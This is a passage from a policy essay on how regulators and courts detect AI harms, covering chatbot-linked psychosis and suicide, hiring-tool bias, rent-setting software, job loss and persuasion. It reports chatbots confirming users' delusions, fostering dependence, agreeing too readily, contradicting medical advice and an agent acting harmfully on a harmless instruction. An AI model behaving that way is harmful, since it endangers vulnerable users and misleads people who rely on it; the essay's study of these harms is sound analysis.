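But the comparison with a tool does not settle cases where a customer gives an agent a harmless instruction and the agent does something harmful instead. Ferguson's knowledge test does not fit either, because it concerns a supplier who has reason to expect that the *customer* will break the law. The FTC would have to argue that releasing the agent was itself unfair, using evidence that the developer's safeguards were likely to fail and that their failure was likely to cause substantial injury.

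## Psychological harm from chatbots

The FTC could build a case around the widower's six unwanted subscription payments. Most people who become ill or dependent while using a chatbot have no comparable financial loss for the agency to cite, because many of the products are free and harms such as a month of sleeplessness have no clear dollar value. Regulators have learned about these people mainly from their families, their doctors and the companies' own statistics.

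### Injury, illness and false belief

The man whose chatbot dismissed his chest pain suffered a physical injury to his heart. The student who got the date of the Treaty of Versailles wrong came away with a false belief but was otherwise unharmed. Psychological harm falls between these cases, with no sharp boundary between it and either one.

Suicide falls on the border between psychological and physical harm. Several families have sued chatbot companies over a child's suicide, alleging that the chatbot had already harmed the child by drawing them into dependence or despair. That allegation is better described as psychological harm, but the death helps their case more because no judge would doubt that it is an injury.

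The spiritual awakenings that some users report in conversation with a chatbot are on the border between false belief and psychological harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety in mental health, notes that such experiences can badly unsettle people without being a recognised mental illness. A man who believes that a chatbot has chosen him as its messenger, but who still sleeps, works and sees his friends, has only a false belief. If he stops doing those things, the harm is psychological, even if his condition fits no diagnosis.

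### How many people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The shares come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), which gives these totals:

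| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them together would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warned that at such low rates, a small difference in method can change the numbers a great deal. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detection system that catches 40 of them, misses 10, and wrongly flags only 30 of the other 99,950 will report 70 people, or 0.07 percent. Thirty of those 70 will be mistakes.

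The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Between 1 and 2 percent of American adults report in federal surveys that they made a suicide plan in the past year, so a service with 800 million people using it would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on them.

OpenAI cautioned that its future measurements might not be comparable with these. Most of the later figures come from surveys, which count how many people use chatbots in a certain way, not how many become ill. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, published in November 2026, reported that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reported on an early-2026 poll of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. In the poll, 51 percent found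 it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68 percent with friends and 37 percent with a psychologist.

Gallup ran the largest of these surveys, questioning more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice (Gault 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI changes people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so few can have relied on a chatbot alone.

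Surveys may also miss much of people's emotional use of chatbots. Shimabukuro (2026) cites a Stanford study of people who donated their Character.AI chat logs. Fewer than 12 percent named companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, yet more than 80 percent of the donated conversations involved seeking emotional or social support. People who donate their logs may not be typical users.

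### What the studies show about cause

A few weeks of using a chatbot seems to have little effect on the average person's loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect, and it lasted only three weeks, while the worst cases involve months of use.

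A larger trial, by Fang and colleagues (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks and varied whether they typed or spoke to the chatbot and what they talked about. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is worse than not using one. The participants who spent the most time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

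There is also evidence of benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but significantly faster among people who had the app. This is weak evidence about a general chatbot that agrees with whatever its user types, but it makes it hard to argue that talking to software is harmful in itself.

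The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a longer study with less encouraging results, published in *Psychological Science*, which covered more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries over 12 months. It reports that chatbots did not relieve loneliness and probably added to it. The researchers recorded major life events that might both make a person lonely and lead them to use a chatbot, but they did not decide who used one, so they could not rule out every other explanation.

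Psychosis is too rare for researchers to learn much about it from any of these studies. Suppose that 0.07 percent of people would show signs of psychosis or mania over a certain period without using a chatbot, and that using one doubled the figure. A trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In a group of 90, researchers would not expect to see any cases.

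Doctors have therefore had to reason from individual patients. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a British emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behavior. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had told her that a boy she liked liked her back, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

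The girl also had a mild fever and a fast pulse, and her doctors looked extensively for a physical illness. The chat log is good evidence of where her delusions got some of their content, but much weaker evidence of why she became psychotic.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which cause is even harder to establish. A man in his thirties had a manic episode that his doctors attributed to a substance he had taken. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted the medical advice he was getting. It did not start the episode, but it may have prolonged it or kept him from treatment, and a court could treat either as harm.

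*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a provisional mechanism that would fit both cases, in which a user's existing vulnerability and heavy use combine with chatbots' tendency to agree too readily and invent facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also suggests that chatbot use may interact with existing mental health problems. Chatbots probably worsen some vulnerable people's mental health, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

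Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, reviewed electronic health records at a large academic medical center to estimate how common AI psychosis is. They note that earlier work consisted mainly of case reports, opinion pieces and simulations, along with one analysis from Denmark. A review of records can find only the patients whose doctors learned about their chatbot use and wrote it down.

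### Who holds the evidence

The FTC has authority over chatbot companies, whereas the FDA's authority usually depends on a medical claim. The FTC does not ordinarily consider a practice unfair because it causes emotional harm, so the cases so far have relied instead on a death, a false claim about safety or a breach of privacy law. The lack of a signal alerting regulators to harm is a more difficult problem to get around.

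Hospitals are the obvious place to look for evidence of psychological harm from chatbots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) runs the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which draws on a sample of about 100 emergency departments. Coders read the records of patients whose injuries involved a consumer product. They enter numeric codes for the product, diagnosis and body part, and add a short description. The commission then estimates national totals, such as how many people hurt themselves on ladders each year.

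This works well for ladder injuries but poorly for psychological harm. The diagnosis list includes fractures, burns, cuts and poisoning, but apart from a catch-all it has no entry that would fit a delusion or emotional dependence. The product list covers physical goods, so a coder could enter a computer or a telephone but not a conversation that took place on it. If a teenager came in after harming himself, the coder would most naturally enter the object that caused the wound. Death certificates don't help either, because they don't record whom or what the person had been talking to.

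The system is designed this way because the commission's statute covers articles, and a chatbot is hard to describe as one. The commission could still count cases involving chatbots. It has long collected records of shootings for health officials, although guns are outside its remit, and those officials could ask for the same help with chatbots. Emergency doctors would also have to start asking patients about chatbots, as they already ask about alcohol and drugs. Without those questions, a chatbot's role could go unnoticed, as it might have for the 13-year-old girl whose parents found the messages only because they took away her phone.

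Chatbot companies have their own signals that a user may be at risk. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, alleged in their lawsuit that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarizes a press release in which California's attorney general said that Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged. Carmakers on NHTSA's list must report a serious crash within five days, but no similar federal rule required either company to tell a regulator about these users.

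Character.AI's records became an asset for sale when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the records include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belong to minors, and 42 attorneys general opposed the sale because the company had promised never to sell users' data. A chatbot on the platform that posed as a therapist had told testers that "anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to the states' filing, which Jones (2026) quotes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

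The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

The attorneys general have good reason to keep these chats from a little-known buyer, but the chats are also one of the best records of how teenagers become attached to chatbots. A court order to destroy them would protect users' privacy but make it impossible to find out what had happened to those users. An agency could avoid this by taking a sealed copy for research, though it would have to protect the intimate conversations of millions of people.

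Even with full records, it is difficult to show that a chatbot caused psychological harm. OpenAI had psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies to distressed users were acceptable, and they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If specialists often disagree about whether a reply was acceptable, a court will find it even harder to decide whether that reply made somebody ill.

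### What the FTC and the states have done

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, and how they make money from keeping users engaged. These orders give the FTC access to internal counts that hospital statistics lack. But the answers stay confidential unless the commission publishes them, as it eventually did in its study of social media, so the FTC may now know a good deal that doctors and legislators don't.

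The FTC's newer investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers may have little to do with users' mental health. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026), officials did not say what conduct they were investigating, and news reports linked the investigation to wider worries about AI safety.

States have acted more directly, by suing OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

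All eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer-protection law and accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. A state that shows OpenAI knew of risks and advertised the product as safe may not have to prove that ChatGPT made any particular user ill. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states are seeking changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages, and some also want limits on the development of self-improving AI. A law against misleading customers seems unlikely to support that last request.

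*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has built protections for teenagers, and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average doesn't show how many teenagers use ChatGPT heavily. If one in a hundred spent five hours a day on it, that would add only three minutes to the average. OpenAI could easily publish how many users spend that long.

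The states can build on a recent settlement with Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to end a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolve the claims of nearly every state. But those cases took years, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the ChatGPT models involved by the time a court hears the evidence.

### The families' lawsuits

Private suits came before the states' suits and have probably done more to expose the problem. In late 2024, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI, alleging that sexual and emotional abuse by the platform led to his suicide. More families sued, and the company settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount (Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*). Seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025 accused ChatGPT of emotional manipulation, according to a law center's announcement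 cited in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026). OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits.

A family that sues can compel the company to hand over relevant documents before trial, much as a regulator can. The family also often has the chat log from the child's device. But a settlement normally ends this process early. No court decided whether Character.AI's product caused any of the deaths, and whatever the company's files show about other users need not become public. A regulator that wanted to learn from the cases would have to rely on the complaints, which give only the families' side.

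### California's reports and Italy's fine

Since January 2026, a California law passed in 2025 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. An injured user can sue without waiting for an official to act. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) treats this as important. New York and Connecticut have also passed laws on companion chatbots.

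From July 2027, the California law will also require operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made and to describe their procedures. The office will publish the data. Suppose that two companies each have two million Californian users, and one reports 20,000 referrals while the other reports 5,000. The second may have fewer users in trouble, or its software may miss three-quarters of them. Operators do not have to report test results that would help distinguish these explanations, such as how many suicidal messages the software misses. The reports also do not cover delusion or dependence.

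Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to act against Replika, a companion chatbot. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, finding among other things that the company had no adequate way to check users' ages.

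A privacy authority has two advantages over the FTC. It can regulate almost any chatbot, because what people type about themselves is personal data, and it can act without showing that anybody became ill. Because the Italian case did not require such proof, it did not establish whether Replika had damaged anyone's mental health. France's privacy regulator has come closer to addressing that question by helping to pay for the 2026 poll of young Europeans.

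### Whether the alarm is overdone

Many people in the technology industry think legislators are overreacting. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) writes that every new technology sets off a reflex to protect children, and counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose wants policymakers to avoid moral panic, give parents better controls and address documented harms, without age checks or blanket bans that would cut children off from useful tools.

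Some evidence supports this view. The word-game trial found no harm on average, and the Flourish app helped. People with psychosis have also built delusions around radio and television, and nobody concluded that broadcasting had made them ill. A chatbot may be the only thing a lonely person can talk to late at night, so a law requiring companies to cut off distressed users could leave that person worse off.

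The reply is that the companies hold the missing evidence. Most universities cannot run a trial that needs 68,000 people, but that is less than a thousandth of OpenAI's users. OpenAI also changes its product often enough to create natural experiments. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 27 percent of a set of difficult mental-health conversations, and the updated version in October did so in 92 percent. If some users received the update weeks before others, OpenAI could check whether signs of psychosis became less common among them. *Optimising for Flourishing* reports that academic researchers have already run a small version of this test, assigning people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks.

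Companies cooperate with researchers to some extent. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) describes a Stanford workshop in November 2025 on the evidence about AI companions, in which OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI took part. But companies choose what to share, and a company that revealed its product was making people ill would be giving evidence to everyone suing it. Ambrose's advice to concentrate on documented harms is sensible only if somebody other than the companies can document them. The FTC could order companies to hand over the comparison's results under the same power it used in 2025.

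Even chat records would not show what happened to users after they stopped typing. They may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or gone into hospital. To find out which, researchers would have to link the chats to medical records, as drug-safety researchers do with prescriptions. The FTC lacks the medical records needed to do this, and the health agencies lack the chats.

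## Harm spread thinly over many people

Victims of a diffuse harm often don't know that anything has happened to them, so they have nothing to report to a regulator. By contrast, when a person loses touch with reality, their relatives can usually see that something is wrong, even if nobody can prove that a chatbot caused it.

### Three forms of diffuse harm

In the simplest case, a company causes many people a small loss each, as when the pricing program overcharged two million customers by a dollar a month. Every victim has a definite loss, and the company's billing records list their names.

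A *statistical shift* is a change in how often something bad happens to members of a group. If a scoring model leads a bank to refuse loans to women slightly more often than to equally reliable men, some women are worse off, but nobody can tell which ones, because the bank might have refused any of them anyway.

A *joint effect* comes from many systems or firms together, although each may be acting acceptably. Twenty funds selling the same bonds on one model's advice would produce one, and employers sharing a hiring tool could too. Suppose that ten employers each accept 10 percent of applicants. If they choose independently, about 35 of every 100 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same model and it gives each person the same score every time, 90 of the 100 will be rejected by all of them. Each employer still accepts 10 percent, so an inspector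 who visited any one of them would notice nothing unusual.

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) classifies harms by whose interest suffers. When a biased facial recognition system misidentifies a Black man, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to all the people of colour the system misjudges. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everybody shares, such as living in a society that treats people equally, and it affects even people the system never scanned. Small losses are collective harm. A statistical shift can involve all three kinds, while a joint effect may damage a shared interest, such as a stable market, even if no single firm has wronged anyone.

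Smuha also explains why victims rarely complain. Many never learn of the harm or cannot prove what caused it, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. Others know about the harm but consider their loss too small to be worth challenging, which is the threshold problem.

The FTC can overcome the threshold problem because its unfairness test lets it add small losses together. The agency has more difficulty acting on statistical shifts, though it has done so at least once. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. But that case also involved individual victims, whom staff had followed, searched or accused in the shops.

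The FTC mostly cannot act on the combined effects of many companies' practices, because Section 5 requires it to show that a particular company's practice was unlawful. European law has a similar gap. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues in *Collective Societal Risks* that EU rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and miss the cumulative effects of AI systems that are each lawful.

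### A gap of one percentage point

Suppose a screening tool passes 10 percent of the men who apply for jobs and 9 percent of equally qualified women. For every million women who apply, it turns away 10,000 who would have passed at the men's rate. None of them can know that she is one of the 10,000, because 90 of every 91 women the tool rejects would have failed at the men's rate too.

An investigator could not see the gap in a few hundred files either, because pass rates vary by chance. Statisticians usually plan a comparison so that it has a 5 percent chance of finding a gap where none exists and an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. The number of applicants needed in each group is then approximately

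n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. For pass rates of 0.10 and 0.09, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1719 ÷ 0.0001, or about 13,500. Smaller gaps take far larger samples:

| Men's pass rate | Women's pass rate | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
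| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 55,000 |

An employer that hears from 500 women a year would need 27 years of applications to detect the one-point gap. The company that sells the tool could detect it much faster by pooling its customers' data, if it knew which applicants were women. Workday, whose recruiting software many large American employers use, handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, according to testimony cited in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). At that pace, 27,000 applications arrive about every 40 minutes.

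### How the EEOC learns of bias

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against job discrimination. It depends mainly on individual workers, who file more than 88,000 complaints a year (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). A worker normally has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a formal complaint, called a *charge*. The EEOC then notifies the employer and can subpoena relevant records. It may try to settle the case, sue, or send the worker a letter giving permission to sue.

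This process can catch a crude rule, such as automatic rejection by age. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. An applicant had discovered this by submitting two applications that were identical except for the date of birth, and getting an interview only with the later date. The company paid $365,000. The same test would be unlikely to reveal a one-point gap, because both applications would usually get the same answer.

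An EEOC commissioner can also file a charge without a worker's complaint, but needs some reason to suspect a particular employer. That reason can come from a form that companies with at least 100 employees have had to file every year since 1966, giving the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff in ten job categories. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal said the forms had shown that nearly all the employees of Vallarta, a California supermarket chain, were Hispanic. The agency is investigating whether Vallarta failed to recruit or hire non-Hispanic people.

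Smuha recommends this sort of monitoring for AI. The idea comes from environmental law, under which public bodies take their own measurements without waiting for someone to fall ill. The form is a crude version of such monitoring because it covers a company's employees but not its applicants, and it omits age.

In July 2026 the EEOC nonetheless voted two to one to propose ending the requirement. It argued that the burden on employers outweighed the "marginal benefits" (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, added that the forms might encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. The argument about burden has some force for AI, because the forms cannot show what a screening tool did. But they help the agency decide where to look, and the proposal would leave it more dependent on charges.

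### The retreat of 2025

The legal claim that fits a one-point gap is disparate impact, a theory based on effects that the CFPB has dropped for lending. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC then told its staff to close, by September 30, pending charges based only on this theory, with limited exceptions. Workers would get letters by the end of October and have 90 days to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025).

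Workers whose disparate impact charges the EEOC closed kept their rights, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and a president cannot repeal a statute. But they lost access to the agency's money and subpoenas (2LT, *Critics warn EEOC retreat weakens protections against algorithmic bias*, 2025). The EEOC can subpoena an employer's records only for a charge it is investigating, so each closed charge also ended its access to that employer's hiring data. A lawsuit described by the National Law Review challenges the closures.

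Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has also eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labor economists, whom it would need to run comparisons like the one above. But the EEOC had hardly begun to use that ability before 2025. According to the law firm, it had never sued an employer over its use of AI, though this evidently does not count the case against iTutorGroup, which involved a simple age limit.

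Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on unintentional bias in hiring. The guidelines include a rule of thumb that a group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. A tool that passes 9 percent of women and 10 percent of men would satisfy it, so even the old approach tolerated small gaps that affect many people.

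Some states and cities are filling part of the gap. Curl and Rozenshtein point to an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring and to California's rules on automated employment systems. New York City requires employers to publish yearly audits comparing certain hiring tools' results by applicants' sex and race, but not by age.

In the United Kingdom the obstacle is money. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35 percent cut. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that regulators thought existing equality law largely adequate for AI, but that much of their enforcement begins only after problems arise.

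### What the Workday lawsuit brought out

Most public evidence about AI hiring at scale has come from one rejected applicant. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and got none of them, with some rejections coming within hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. His lawyers argued that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 the court allowed the claims to proceed, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

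In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let other applicants over 40 join the age claim against Workday, in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. HR Dive reported that Lin also ordered the company to list the customers that had turned on its HiredScore AI features. The list went to an administrator and was not made public.

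More than 15,000 people have joined the AI hiring lawsuit against Workday. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, the company asked Judge Lin to break up the group. Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It also compares 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature with nearly 500 that had not, and applicants to both groups reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence.

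That comparison proves little because applicants would mostly report rejection or silence whether or not a tool was biased. Employers using Workday made about 27 million job offers in 2024, fewer than eight for every 100 applications. A better test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants at the 112 employers before and after they turned the feature on.

The plaintiffs can't run that test because the data Workday handed over do not include ages. Their expert did not analyze age and gave no opinion on causation. The group is larger than the 13,500 in the earlier example, but everybody in it is over 40, so it includes no younger people to compare them with. Lin will hear the arguments in March 2027.

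### Why TransUnion limits private plaintiffs

Workday also argues that none of the 15,000 has shown an injury that its software caused. Federal courts take this objection seriously, partly because of a 2021 Supreme Court decision about a car buyer, Sergio Ramirez. A Nissan dealer had refused to sell to him after the credit bureau TransUnion flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names.

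Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. During the period covered by the case, TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses. The Court held, five to four, that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false alerts. It found that the other 6,332 had not suffered a concrete harm, because TransUnion had not sent their reports to any outside business in that period.

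The limit comes from Article III of the Constitution, which confines federal courts to real disputes between parties with something at stake. Agencies do not face the same obstacle. The FTC or the EEOC can demand records before anyone has been injured, if its statute allows, because an investigation is not a lawsuit. When the government sues, it enforces the law on the public's behalf and needs no injury of its own, although a statute may still require proof of injury to consumers, as the FTC's unfairness test does.

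The majority in *TransUnion* relied on this difference. It reasoned that the Constitution leaves general enforcement of the law to the executive branch, which answers to voters, and that private plaintiffs without injuries should not take over that role. The argument is reasonable as long as the executive enforces the law. When an agency stops pursuing a kind of statistical harm, as the EEOC has with disparate impact, people who cannot trace an injury to a system cannot sue in federal court. State courts don't have to follow Article III, and some accept such cases.

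### Rents set by software

Antitrust law has reached one diffuse harm that tenants could hardly have detected. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the software used private data on current leases from competing landlords. A tenant could see that the rent had gone up, but not what it would have been if the landlords had set their prices separately. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that such software cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month, and about $3.8 billion in total in 2023.

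Journalists at ProPublica first raised public alarm about RealPage in 2022. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024. The department could compel documents, and one it cited recorded a landlord's view that using other subscribers' private data to recommend rents was "classic price fixing". In November 2025 RealPage agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to accept a monitor and to stop using competing landlords' private data less than a year old to recommend rents.

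The government did not have to identify the tenants who had overpaid or prove how much each had lost. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and landlords who shared data through a common supplier had arguably made such an agreement. The law would help much less if each landlord bought separate software that used only public listings, and each program learned that rents stayed high when it did not undercut its neighbours. Tenants might pay the same extra $70, but the government would have no agreement to prosecute.

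### Job loss

Job loss from automation is a harder case because it is not a recognised harm. The signal is comparatively good, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys households and employers every month and publishes estimates of employment, layoffs and pay.

Even so, its household survey is too small to track many individual occupations. If 200,000 of 160 million workers were translators, a survey covering 50,000 workers would include about 62 of them. If AI then eliminated a tenth of translators' jobs, the number in the survey would fall by about six, which is well within chance variation. Payroll and tax records cover far more workers, but they do not show why a job disappeared.

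Better statistics would not give any agency a case, because American employers may generally replace workers with software, just as they may replace them with a cheaper supplier. A federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but it does not restrict the decision to lay workers off, and workers have to enforce it themselves in court. Curl and Rozenshtein think comprehensive legislation on AI's economic effects is unlikely soon, partly because nobody can predict what the technology will be able to do.

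Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to somebody's interests, and the real disagreement is over whether a setback is wrongful. A translator who loses her living has suffered a setback, but most people would not say that her customers wronged her by choosing a cheaper service. If millions of people lost their jobs within a few years, the damage to tax revenue, towns and families could be a societal harm even if each dismissal was fair. Governments have usually dealt with such losses through unemployment insurance and retraining, which do not require anyone to have broken the law.

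An agency could still collect the facts when it has no violation to pursue. In 2025 New York added a question about automation to the form employers use to notify the state of mass layoffs. The answers depend on employers' honesty, and a company has little to gain from ticking the box.

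## Harm to what people know and believe

No American agency keeps figures on how often chatbots misinform people or change their minds, whereas employment statistics include workers who lose their jobs to software. Federal law would rarely let an agency act on figures about chatbots even if they existed. Unlike delusions, epistemic harm can affect people who are mentally well. It takes at least four forms: false answers, persuasion, sameness of opinion and loss of skill.

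### What researchers have measured

False answers are fairly easy to measure, because a tester can ask several chatbots the same questions and check the replies. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 percent, and 20 percent contained major inaccuracies. ChatGPT still named Francis as pope after his death. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and may judge sourcing more harshly than most users would. The companies have also replaced the models since, so the percentages are out of date.

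The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model, and the researchers measured how far their views moved. Extra training for persuasiveness increased the effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions to the model increased it by as much as 27 percent. If an ordinary chatbot moved people 8 points on a 100-point scale, those gains would take it to about 12 and 10 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model both mattered less.

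The models persuaded people largely by producing a lot of relevant information quickly. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. A campaign that trains a chatbot to win arguments may therefore spread falsehoods without intending to. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and few voters will choose to argue about politics with a chatbot.

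Persuasion is not harmful in itself. In a 2024 experiment, a chatbot argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed and reduced their belief by about 20 percent on average. A regulator that wanted to act on persuasion would have to distinguish cases like this from manipulation, and so decide which beliefs people are better off without.

Researchers know much less about whether AI makes people's opinions more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as better, but those stories also resembled one another more. An earlier study by Jakesch and colleagues dealt more directly with opinion. It asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favored one side. Those people's posts tended to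 favor that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. If millions of people used one such assistant, public debate could narrow even if each person got reasonable suggestions, much as ten employers using one hiring tool can shut out the same applicants. Nobody yet knows whether this has happened across a whole country.

A good randomized trial provides evidence of loss of skill. Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that everyone took without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

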